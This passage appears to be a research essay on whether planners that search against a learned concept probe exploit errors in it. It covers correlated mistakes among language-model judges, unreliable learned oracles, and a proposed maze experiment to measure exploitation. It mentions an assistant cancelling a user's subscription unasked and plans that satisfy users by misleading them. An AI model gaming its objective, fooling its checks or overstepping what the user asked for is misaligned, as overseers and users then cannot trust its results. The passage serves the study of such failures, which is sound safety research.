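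Human judges recognize many concepts that nobody can write down as a rule. But they are slow, and detecting rare exploits takes many judgments. To be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below 1%, an experimenter needs about 300 outcomes with no exploits. Judges also can't check some claims just by reading them, such as a claim about an obscure court case. If the same judges labelled the probe's training data, the readout probably has their blind spots too.

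A separately trained network is much cheaper, but it may have learned the same shortcuts. Disagreement between the two networks is also hard to interpret. In the IL-23 work, one structure prediction method gave 50 designs an average confidence of 30 out of 100, while AlphaFold, given a starting structure, gave them 86. An experimenter who took the lower figure as proof of exploitation would have rejected protein chains that the researchers consider sound. The researchers attribute the failure to the contact surface.

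A second probe on the same network is the weakest check, because no probe can distinguish cheese from a yellow block if the network represents both by the same numbers. A second probe can still detect errors that are only in the original probe, as when Fel and colleagues refitted a probe after training and found that the network still represented the concept.

### Designs tested by exact and learned oracles

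Researchers in offline model-based optimization have faced the same choice of check for years. Their algorithms receive a fixed set of designs with measured scores and must propose better ones without new measurements. Most learn a score from the data and search for designs that maximize it, much as a planner maximizes a probe. A final check, called an oracle, then evaluates the proposals.

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) assembles eight such tasks. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark usually reports the best score. For short DNA sequences, the oracle is a table of measurements covering every possible sequence. For robot bodies it is a simulator, and for superconductors and drug molecules it is a learned model. The benchmark forbids algorithms from using the oracle during training or to tune their settings.

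The exact oracles show that a learned score can be a good target for optimization on one task and a bad one on another. The baseline method optimizes a learned score for 200 steps, starting from the 128 best designs in the data. In the table, 0 is the worst design in the full data set and 1 is the best. The algorithms see only part of that data set.

| Task | Best design in the data | Best after climbing the learned score |
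|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences of 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.57 | 0.29 |

For the robot, the simulator showed that the search made the designs worse. A method that penalizes a learned score for overestimating unfamiliar designs reached 0.94 on the same task.

The learned oracles train on more data than the algorithms see, including better designs. On designs held back from training, their rankings correlated with the measured rankings at about 0.92 for superconductors and 0.71 for the drug molecules. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such oracles may be inaccurate, but accept this to include tasks that would otherwise need a laboratory.

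Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) question in *Overconfident Oracles* whether learned oracles are reliable enough to compare design methods. They retrained an oracle for fluorescent proteins with five random seeds and used each version to rank 12 design methods, and three different methods came first across the five rankings. When they changed the oracle's architecture, the two methods that came first and second under one oracle were tenth and last under the other two.

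On a task with 50-letter DNA sequences, one method came first under every seed. Surana and colleagues attribute its success to the oracle's errors on unfamiliar sequences. The oracle scored sequences made entirely of A or entirely of T at 0.78 and 0.86, although the best measured sequence in the data scores 0.73. Fewer than 30% of the winning method's designs passed basic tests of biological plausibility. All five oracles had learned from the same data, so their agreement was not evidence that the designs were good.

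They also trained an oracle on 1% of the 8-letter DNA table and compared its predictions with the remaining 99%. The errors were largest for the best and worst sequences. A search for good designs ends at one of those extremes, so an average error over the whole table would understate the error there.

Researchers still use Design-Bench. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) compares 25 methods on five of its tasks, but adds objectives defined by formulas to allow exact checks of every point. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review, lists inaccurate oracles as a limitation of the scientific design tasks.

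### Mistakes that language models share

For concepts such as truth or harmlessness, the usual second network is another language model, often from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a more accurate model as the check may therefore make the check less independent.

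Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

Later measurements also found that models' errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 91% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found between human forecasters.

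A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine language models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding judges of the same kind barely helps, because the formula approaches 1/ρ, here about 2.6 votes, however large the panel.

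Using judges from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. On one benchmark, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. Mixing frontier models with smaller open ones added more independent evidence, although it did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

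All these figures come from standard test material, not from outputs that a search had optimized against one of the models, so they measure how often models share mistakes that arise without such optimization. The miss rate for optimized outputs could be higher or lower, depending on whether the search ends at a mistake the models share or one specific to the model it optimized against.

### Blind judging, matched controls and separate selection

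Nguyen and colleagues noticed that once people know which class the network assigned to a strange image, they can often begin to see why. A judge who is told that the planner was looking for a starfish will probably accept more exploits as starfish than one who is asked what the picture shows. Judges should therefore see optimized and ordinary outcomes in random order, without the readout score or the search budget. Where possible, they should describe each outcome before they learn which concept it is supposed to have.

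The ordinary outcomes also serve as controls. For each optimized outcome, the experimenter picks an ordinary one with about the same readout score and checks both. Suppose 30% of the optimized outcomes that score 0.98 fail. That alone might mean only that the readout is often wrong at 0.98. But if just 4% of the ordinary outcomes with that score fail, the search is finding outcomes with misleadingly high scores.

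With best-of-*n* sampling, the planner chooses by score alone, so a winning candidate that scores 0.98 is exactly as likely to be genuine as any other random candidate with that score. The matched comparison will therefore show no difference, even when a larger pool leads the planner to the yellow block almost every time. Only a comparison between search budgets reveals that failure. Searches that move far from the default behaviour, such as the cross-entropy method, can fail the matched comparison as well.

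There may be no ordinary outcomes to match at the highest scores. The experimenter can then construct genuine successes by hand, for instance by placing the mouse beside the cheese in an unusual maze, and confirm that they pass the check.

The planner also must not use the check to select plans. Suppose the planner in the opening example discards every plan that fails the check, which has a 70% miss rate. Of 100 outcomes, 80 are genuine and 20 are exploits, and the check misses 14 of the exploits. Filtering lowers the share of exploits from 20% to 15%, but the check can't detect any of those that remain. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check is a sensible part of a planner because it filters out some exploits, but for that reason it can't also be used to evaluate the planner.

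*Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) describes confidence scores from structure predictors as standard measures of success in protein design, and adds that the same scores can serve as rewards during the search. If they do, a success rate based on them partly reflects how much the search optimized the scores.

Training the network on its own failures does not solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling images to the training data as an extra class. The retrained digit network recognized the old images, but new searches still found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

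### When judges disagree about an extreme outcome

Judges disagree about whether some outcomes have the concept. Suppose an assistant retargeted at "respects the user's wishes" cancels a subscription that the user has complained about for months but never asked it to cancel. The readout scores this high. One judge thinks the assistant understood her well, and another thinks it overstepped. The outcome could be an exploit or an unusual but true case of the concept. Adding judges would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

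A search is likely to produce more such borderline cases than ordinary behaviour does, because it favours extremes. They resemble Shah's slightly impure diamonds, which count as a success or a failure depending on how pure a diamond has to be.

Reporting disputed outcomes separately is more informative than taking a majority vote, which hides disagreement among the judges. If the judges unanimously reject 12 outcomes in 100 and split on another 10, the exploit rate is between 12% and 22%. Matched controls also help. If judges split on 2% of ordinary outcomes and 10% of optimized ones with the same readout score, the search is moving toward borderline cases of the concept, whether or not the disputed outcomes count as exploits.

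Disagreement among people also limits what we can conclude from a network's "errors". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic judge disagreed with human raters in nearly all the same places. This may be due to shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or, on some items, disagreement among the raters themselves, and the data could not separate these causes. So when automatic judges and people disagree about an extreme outcome, the people are not necessarily right.

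Experimenters can settle some disputes by writing down the concept's boundary before the experiment, but the search will probably find cases they did not foresee. They can then revise the definition, as long as they apply the new version to fresh outcomes. Otherwise they may adjust the boundary until the results look the way they hoped. For a concept like the user's wishes, they could also ask the user, though her answer may depend on whether she liked the result.

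## A combined experiment and what each result would show

A good test of self-exploitation needs a search that works for the new goal, a readout from the planner's own network, a search budget that varies while everything else stays the same, and an independent check. No published study appears to have all four, but several have two or three.

### The closest published studies

Tian and colleagues came closest, because they executed the plan after every round and checked the outcome in the simulator. But their planner aimed at a goal picture, not a concept. Zhang and Li (2026) also used goal pictures in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* For each of 144 problems per task, they executed dozens of the planner's own candidates and compared the model's ranking with the actual outcomes. They tried only two search budgets, 5 rounds of 64 candidates and 30 rounds of 300.

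Between those budgets, the success of a single plan rose in every setting they tested, for example from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT with JEPA-WM. This could be consistent with the decline that Tian and colleagues found on Wall. Success there peaked at round 11, so a comparison of 5 rounds with 30 could show an increase and miss the fall after that peak. The two teams also used different trained versions of DINO-WM.

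Older robotics research did give planners a concept. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), Xie, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize goals such as "the fork is to the right of the plate" from five examples of success, and the planner maximized the classifier's score. *Visual Foresight* (2018) describes the same approach, whose main advantage is that the planner can settle on any state that satisfies the goal instead of one pictured state. In both papers, the classifier was a separate network that scored predicted images, so the concept was not the planner's own. Xie and colleagues expected the planner to exploit the classifier's mistakes, so they gave no reward for scores below a threshold. The threshold removes doubtful successes, but a strong search will still find mistakes the classifier is confident about.

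In *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement* (Kee, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a robot tidied tables by searching for arrangements that a network rated as tidy. It succeeded in 88.5% of 750 simulated scenarios, but success mostly meant that the same network's score exceeded 0.85. On ordinary scenes, 92.2% of the tables above that threshold were actually tidy, but the share could be much lower among tables that a search had optimized for the score. Separately, 17 people rearranged finished tables until they were satisfied. They moved objects an average of 57 cm per table, compared with 65 cm and 88 cm for tables tidied by two earlier methods. This result is mildly encouraging, but it covers only one search budget.

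Two papers come nearer to retargeting by turning a sentence into a target in the world model's latent space. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) does this by adding a small network and leaving the world model unchanged. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) trains one network both to forecast and to propose intermediate targets. In both, the planner still moves toward particular states, as it would with a goal image, and does not maximize a score for a concept.

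### A proposed experiment with the mouse

The proposed design below combines parts of these studies. It starts with "cheese reached" because the simulator's state shows exactly when that is true.

1. Build mazes that contain cheese, yellow blocks and other objects. Let the mouse move by small continuous steps, which suits the cross-entropy method.
2. Record the mouse moving mostly at random, with some competent play mixed in. Barbeau and colleagues used this mixture so that their model would see an agent cross from one room to another. Then replay a sample of the recorded actions and confirm that they lead to the recorded pictures. This step would probably have caught the labelling error in the Wall data.
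3. Train a world model on the recordings and freeze it.
4. Train a linear probe on the latent states of real pictures, with the simulator's record of whether the mouse is touching the cheese as the label. Test the probe on mazes that it has never seen.
5. Let the planner search for the plan whose predicted final state gets the highest probe score, with 300 candidates per round for 60 rounds.
6. After every round, execute the current plan from the same starting position and check the simulator's record. The planner never sees that record.

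For each executed plan, the experimenters store the score of the predicted state, the score of the state the mouse actually reaches, and the ground truth, so they can tell forecast errors from readout errors.

The main results are the adversarial rate and the curves of predicted and real success over the rounds. The adversarial rate is the share, among problems solved in at least one round, that the final plan fails. It leaves out problems that were never solved, so the experimenters should also report the share of all problems where the final plan scores above 0.9 but misses the cheese.

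Zhang and Li point out that a planner using the cross-entropy method executes the average of its best candidates, a plan it has never scored. If half of the best candidates pass a wall on the left and half on the right, their average can run into the wall, a failure that has nothing to do with the concept. Scoring the average plan before executing it, and also executing the top-scoring candidate, would reveal such cases.

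A short pilot can set the range of search budgets, since *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) finds that the amount of search a planner needs varies substantially across models and tasks. The paper also finds that planners can succeed about equally often with different actions, so the experiment should compare outcomes rather than how similar the plans are.

The experiment also needs a case in which exploitation ought to occur. In a second version, cheese is the only yellow object in the probe's training mazes, and yellow blocks appear only in the test mazes. The experimenters place the mouse beside a block and confirm that the probe gives a high score. If the planner then searches hard and the measurements still show no exploitation, they are too insensitive for the same result in the main version to mean much.

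### From cheese to a tidy room

A simulator records where every object in a room is, but not where it belongs. The simplest solution is for the experimenters to write a rule, such as toys in the box and cups in the cupboard. The true score is then the share of objects in their proper places, and the experimenters train the probe to predict it.

People's judgments can replace the rule later. In *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), 372 people sorted possible locations for household objects, with ten judgments for each pair of object type and room. A location counts as correct if more than half of the judges chose it. The benchmark's strict measure requires every object to be in a correct place, and its graded measures include the share of judges who accept a placement.

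These labels are less certain than the position of the cheese. Kant and colleagues kept the eight of every ten judgments that agreed best, but agreement was still only fair to moderate for about 90% of the data. People differed most over things like fruit and medicine, which belong in different places in different homes.

The scoring rules also need to cover objects that the planner disturbs. *Housekeep*'s graded measures count only objects that were misplaced at the start or that the agent picked up. A robot that can push things could knock a cup off its shelf without picking it up, so this experiment should count every object in the room. *RoboTidy* (2025) scores choosing a valid container separately from completing the actions, which would reveal when a robot chooses the right cupboard but drops the cup on the way.

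With a graded concept, some overstatement by the probe is normal. Suppose it predicts that 90% of objects are in place after 10 rounds of search and the real figure is 80%. After 30 rounds it predicts 97% and the real figure is 85%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 12, but the room is tidier, so the extra search was useful. If the real figure instead drops to 60%, the search has started to select for errors. It might be choosing plans that push toys behind the sofa, where the camera cannot see them.

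### Separating forecast errors from readout errors

Running the search with and without the learned parts shows where a failure comes from. In this table, "Simulator" means the real simulator runs every candidate plan in place of the world model.

| Forecasts come from | Planner maximizes | What the combination tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | True state | Whether the search can find cheese at all |
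| Simulator | Probe score | Readout errors alone |
| World model | True state, decoded from the forecast | Forecast errors, approximately |
| World model | Probe score | Both kinds of error, as in retargeting |

The combination at the top should be tested first. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) likewise tunes its planner's default settings on a perfect model of the dynamics before testing a learned one. A planner can fail even with perfect forecasts. When Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced a learned world model with the real simulator, success on TwoRoom fell from 87.7% to 85.5%. In 86 of the 87 failures with the simulator, no candidate reached the goal at either of the two checks, so the search had failed. The experiment should therefore execute all 300 candidates from a few rounds and count how many reach the cheese. A probe for "touching the cheese"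 makes this problem worse, since it may score nearly every distant position close to 0 and give the search no direction. Starting the mouse within reach of the cheese helps.

Probe scores on real outcomes, the second combination, are the most direct test of the readout. Zhang and Li ran a similar test with goal images. They ranked the planner's last candidates by the distance from the predicted state to the goal, and again by the distance from the state each candidate really reached. They scored each ranking on a scale where 0 means it always picks the best candidate and 1 means it does no better than chance. On PointMaze, using the real states instead of the predicted ones improved JEPA-WM's score from 0.61 to 0.06, so forecast errors caused most of the poor ranking. On PushT, the score improved only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the main weakness was the distance itself.

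Barbeau and colleagues also tested learned scores on true dynamics, using networks that rate how well a picture matches an instruction. One network reached 6% success in a grid world and 0% in a robot task, and another reached 8.8% and 12.5%. Perfect forecasts therefore don't make up for a bad score. But the figures don't establish whether the planner exploited the scores or the scores carried too little information to guide it, because the researchers did not vary the budget.

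Using the true dynamics is practical only in a simple world. With 300 candidates per round for 60 rounds, each problem takes 18,000 simulator runs, and 200 problems take 3.6 million. Large scoring networks are also impractical. One that Barbeau and colleagues timed took 0.45 seconds per picture, so scoring the 18,000 candidates for a single problem would take more than two hours.

The reverse combination, a learned world model with the true objective, is harder to build. A predicted latent state has no true position for the mouse, so the experimenters have to train a decoder to estimate one, and the decoder is itself a learned readout. Even the true objective can misjudge states that the model predicts badly. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes a simple shooting game whose learned model could not predict the shape of an explosion. Planning with the exact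 reward function did worse than planning with a reward model trained on the faulty forecasts, because the exact function depended on explosions that never appeared in the forecasts. A failure in this combination therefore suggests forecast errors but does not prove them. The 2018 result is also a reason to repeat the main experiment with a probe trained partly on predicted states.

### The random direction

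In this control, the planner maximizes the activations along a random direction of the same length as the probe's. It does the same amount of search, but for a target unrelated to cheese.

The control matters because luck can produce a high adversarial rate. If an aimless plan reaches the cheese 5% of the time and the plans in 30 rounds are independent, at least one plan reaches it on 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 79%, of the problems. The final plan reaches it on only 5%, so the adversarial rate is (79 − 5)/79, about 94%, even though the search had no cheese score to exploit. Plans from real rounds resemble each other, so the true rate would be lower. If the random direction gives an adversarial rate of 40% and the probe gives 45%, the probe's rate is weak evidence of exploitation.

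### A probe from another network

A planner that exploits errors in its own probe might exploit errors in any learned score equally well. To test this, the experimenters train a second network on the same recordings from different random starting weights, fit a probe to it, and have the original planner maximize that probe's score.

The second probe cannot read the first network's latent states, so both networks need a common input. A decoder could provide one by turning the world model's predicted states into pictures. Because decoding adds errors, the planner's own network should also read the decoded pictures. The comparison is then fair, since only the network reading the pictures and its probe differ. If the planner fails more often with its own probe, the likely reason is that the world model and the probe share errors. For example, the first network may represent a cracked wall and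 an open door almost identically, so that its world model predicts a way through and its probe does not detect the mistake.

The probes should be equally accurate on held-out mazes, but models whose probes are about equally accurate can still plan very differently. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four models had probe results within 0.03 of each other on PushT, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, yet their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%. Those probes measured the information in each model and did not serve as the planner's target, so the result is only loosely comparable to this experiment. The experimenters should also compare the probes on executed candidates from the first round, and repeat the comparison with several pairs of networks.

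In this arm, the second network can also score the outcomes that the planner chose using the planner's own probe. This gives the share of exploits that a separately trained network would miss if used as a check.

### A search that developed during training

The main design adds the planner after training, whereas an agent that had acted on its own plans throughout training might have fewer errors left to exploit.

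A fairly easy intermediate version is to retrain the world model on the results of the planner's own plans, as Agrawal and colleagues did. The picture encoder stays frozen, so the same probe still works. This training can correct forecasts, but it doesn't correct the readout's errors because the training data doesn't label whether the mouse reached cheese. If the adversarial rate drops a lot, forecast errors were probably responsible for the adversarial plans.

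An agent with its own search is much harder to get. The evidence of search is best in Sokoban, but *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes retargeting as infeasible there, so someone would first have to build an agent that searches and accepts new goals. Its budget would be measured in thinking steps rather than candidates, so the two agents' results can't be plotted on the same horizontal axis. The experimenters could instead compare how far each agent's real success falls from its peak.

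The last arm tests a part of Turner's argument that doesn't depend on reflection. A network trained on successful plans proposes 100 new plans, and the probe only chooses among them. In the earlier ant experiments, the world model was more useful for choosing among such proposals than as the target of a long search, and the same may be true of a probe.

### How many problems

An arm needs more problems than the number in the calculation, because the adversarial rate counts only solved problems. Tian and colleagues got about 150 solved problems from 200 on Cube.

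Suppose the true rates in two arms are 10% and 25%, with 150 solved problems in each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/150 + 0.25 × 0.75/150) = 0.043,

and the difference of 0.15 is about 3.5 times that. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. Its last column gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no exploit at all.

| Solved problems per arm | Difference in standard errors | Chance of detecting it at the 5% level | Upper bound after no exploits |
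|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 52% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 3.5 | 94% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 4.9 | over 99% | 1.0% |

With 50 problems, the experiment would miss a real difference of this size about half the time. Fifty is still a sensible number for a pilot, and Tian and colleagues suggest it for a first test of a planner. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 10% against 15%, with a probability of 80% takes about 680 solved problems in each arm.

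Using the same mazes in every arm makes the comparison more precise. Tian and colleagues count the problems that only one of two methods solves and apply a sign test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. Suppose that, among the problems both arms solved at some point, 30 end in failure only with the planner's own probe and 10 only with the other network's. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time. Without the restriction to problems that both arms solved, the arms may be compared on different sets of problems that vary in difficulty.

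Testing more mazes does not make up for testing only one network. With 150 solved problems and a rate of 25%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. But the cross-entropy method on Wall had an adversarial rate of 52% with one world model and 14% with another, even though both use the same image encoder. A precise result for one network may not hold for another, so five networks with 150 solved problems each would be far more informative than one network with 750.

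With this many arms, one or two will probably show a difference by chance. The experimenters should name the main comparison in advance and choose the peak round using separate problems so that they don't exaggerate the decline after it.

### What each result would support

The results have different implications for the worry about retargeted search and for Turner's reply that an agent which cares about the concept itself has no reason to look for errors in its readout.

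| Result | The worry about retargeted search | Turner's view |
|---|---|---|
| The planner fails even with the simulator and the true objective | No evidence, because the search is too weak | No evidence |
| Probe score and real success both rise up to the largest budget | Evidence against it, up to that budget | Compatible, but a plain planner cannot confirm it |
| Real success falls with the world model but not with the simulator | Partial support, since the errors are in the forecasts | Compatible, since an agent that wants real cheese has a reason to correct its forecasts |
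| Real success falls with the simulator too | Strong support, since the readout fails under search | Compatible, since a plain planner seeks high scores |
| The same fall occurs when the planner only chooses among learned proposals | Stronger support, since weak selection is enough | Evidence against the claim that good proposals protect an agent |
| The planner's own probe and the other network's probe fail equally often | Support for a problem with learned scores in general | Little bearing |
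| The planner's own probe fails more often | Support for a special danger in using its own concept | Little bearing |
| The planner's own probe fails less often | Evidence that its own concept is the safer target | Little bearing |
| An added search exploits the probe and a learned search does not | The worry applies mainly to planners that engineers add | Some support, though ordinary training feedback could also explain it |

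Most of the results are compatible with Turner's view because none of these planners can reflect on how it searches.

A mixed outcome seems most likely, with different mazes and concepts falling in different rows. Forecast errors caused the failures on Wall, while the readout caused Singh's planner to fail on distant TwoRoom goals. The most worrying result for retargeting would be a decline that occurs in mazes without a planted flaw and persists with the simulator's forecasts and in all five networks.

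### Stronger search, larger models and concepts without a record

A clean result holds only for the search budgets tested. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 gets a falsely high score at a yellow block. A planner that compares 10 candidates ends up there in about 1% of problems, so an experiment with 150 problems has a 22% chance of containing no such case. The 2% bound would be correct for that planner with 10 candidates, but with 10,000, the same planner with the same probe would end up at the yellow block almost every time. Testing larger budgets extends the range the result covers, but a system that people worry about could search harder than any budget tested.

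A larger network could make exploitation either more or less likely. In the gold-score experiments, larger proxy models withstood more optimization, so a larger network may have a better readout. It may also forecast further ahead and find stranger plans. Training the same design at several sizes would show which effect is larger among small world models. Extending that trend to a large language model would be a bold extrapolation, because a language model learns its concepts from text and has no simulator to define them.

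Concepts without ground truth are the hardest case. The tidy room is closer to this case than "cheese reached" because people disagree about what counts as tidy, but a camera and a list of object positions still capture nearly everything relevant. Nobody has a comparable set of measurements for "respects the user's wishes".

The tidy room could at least help to test the judges. People and language models could rate the optimized rooms without access to the simulator's record, and the experimenters could count how many hidden toys each judge missed at each budget. If the miss rate rises with the budget, the same judges deserve less trust where no record exists. If it stays low, that is some reassurance about their ratings of rooms, but hardly any about their ability to detect a plan that satisfies a user by misleading her, since that would depend on different evidence.
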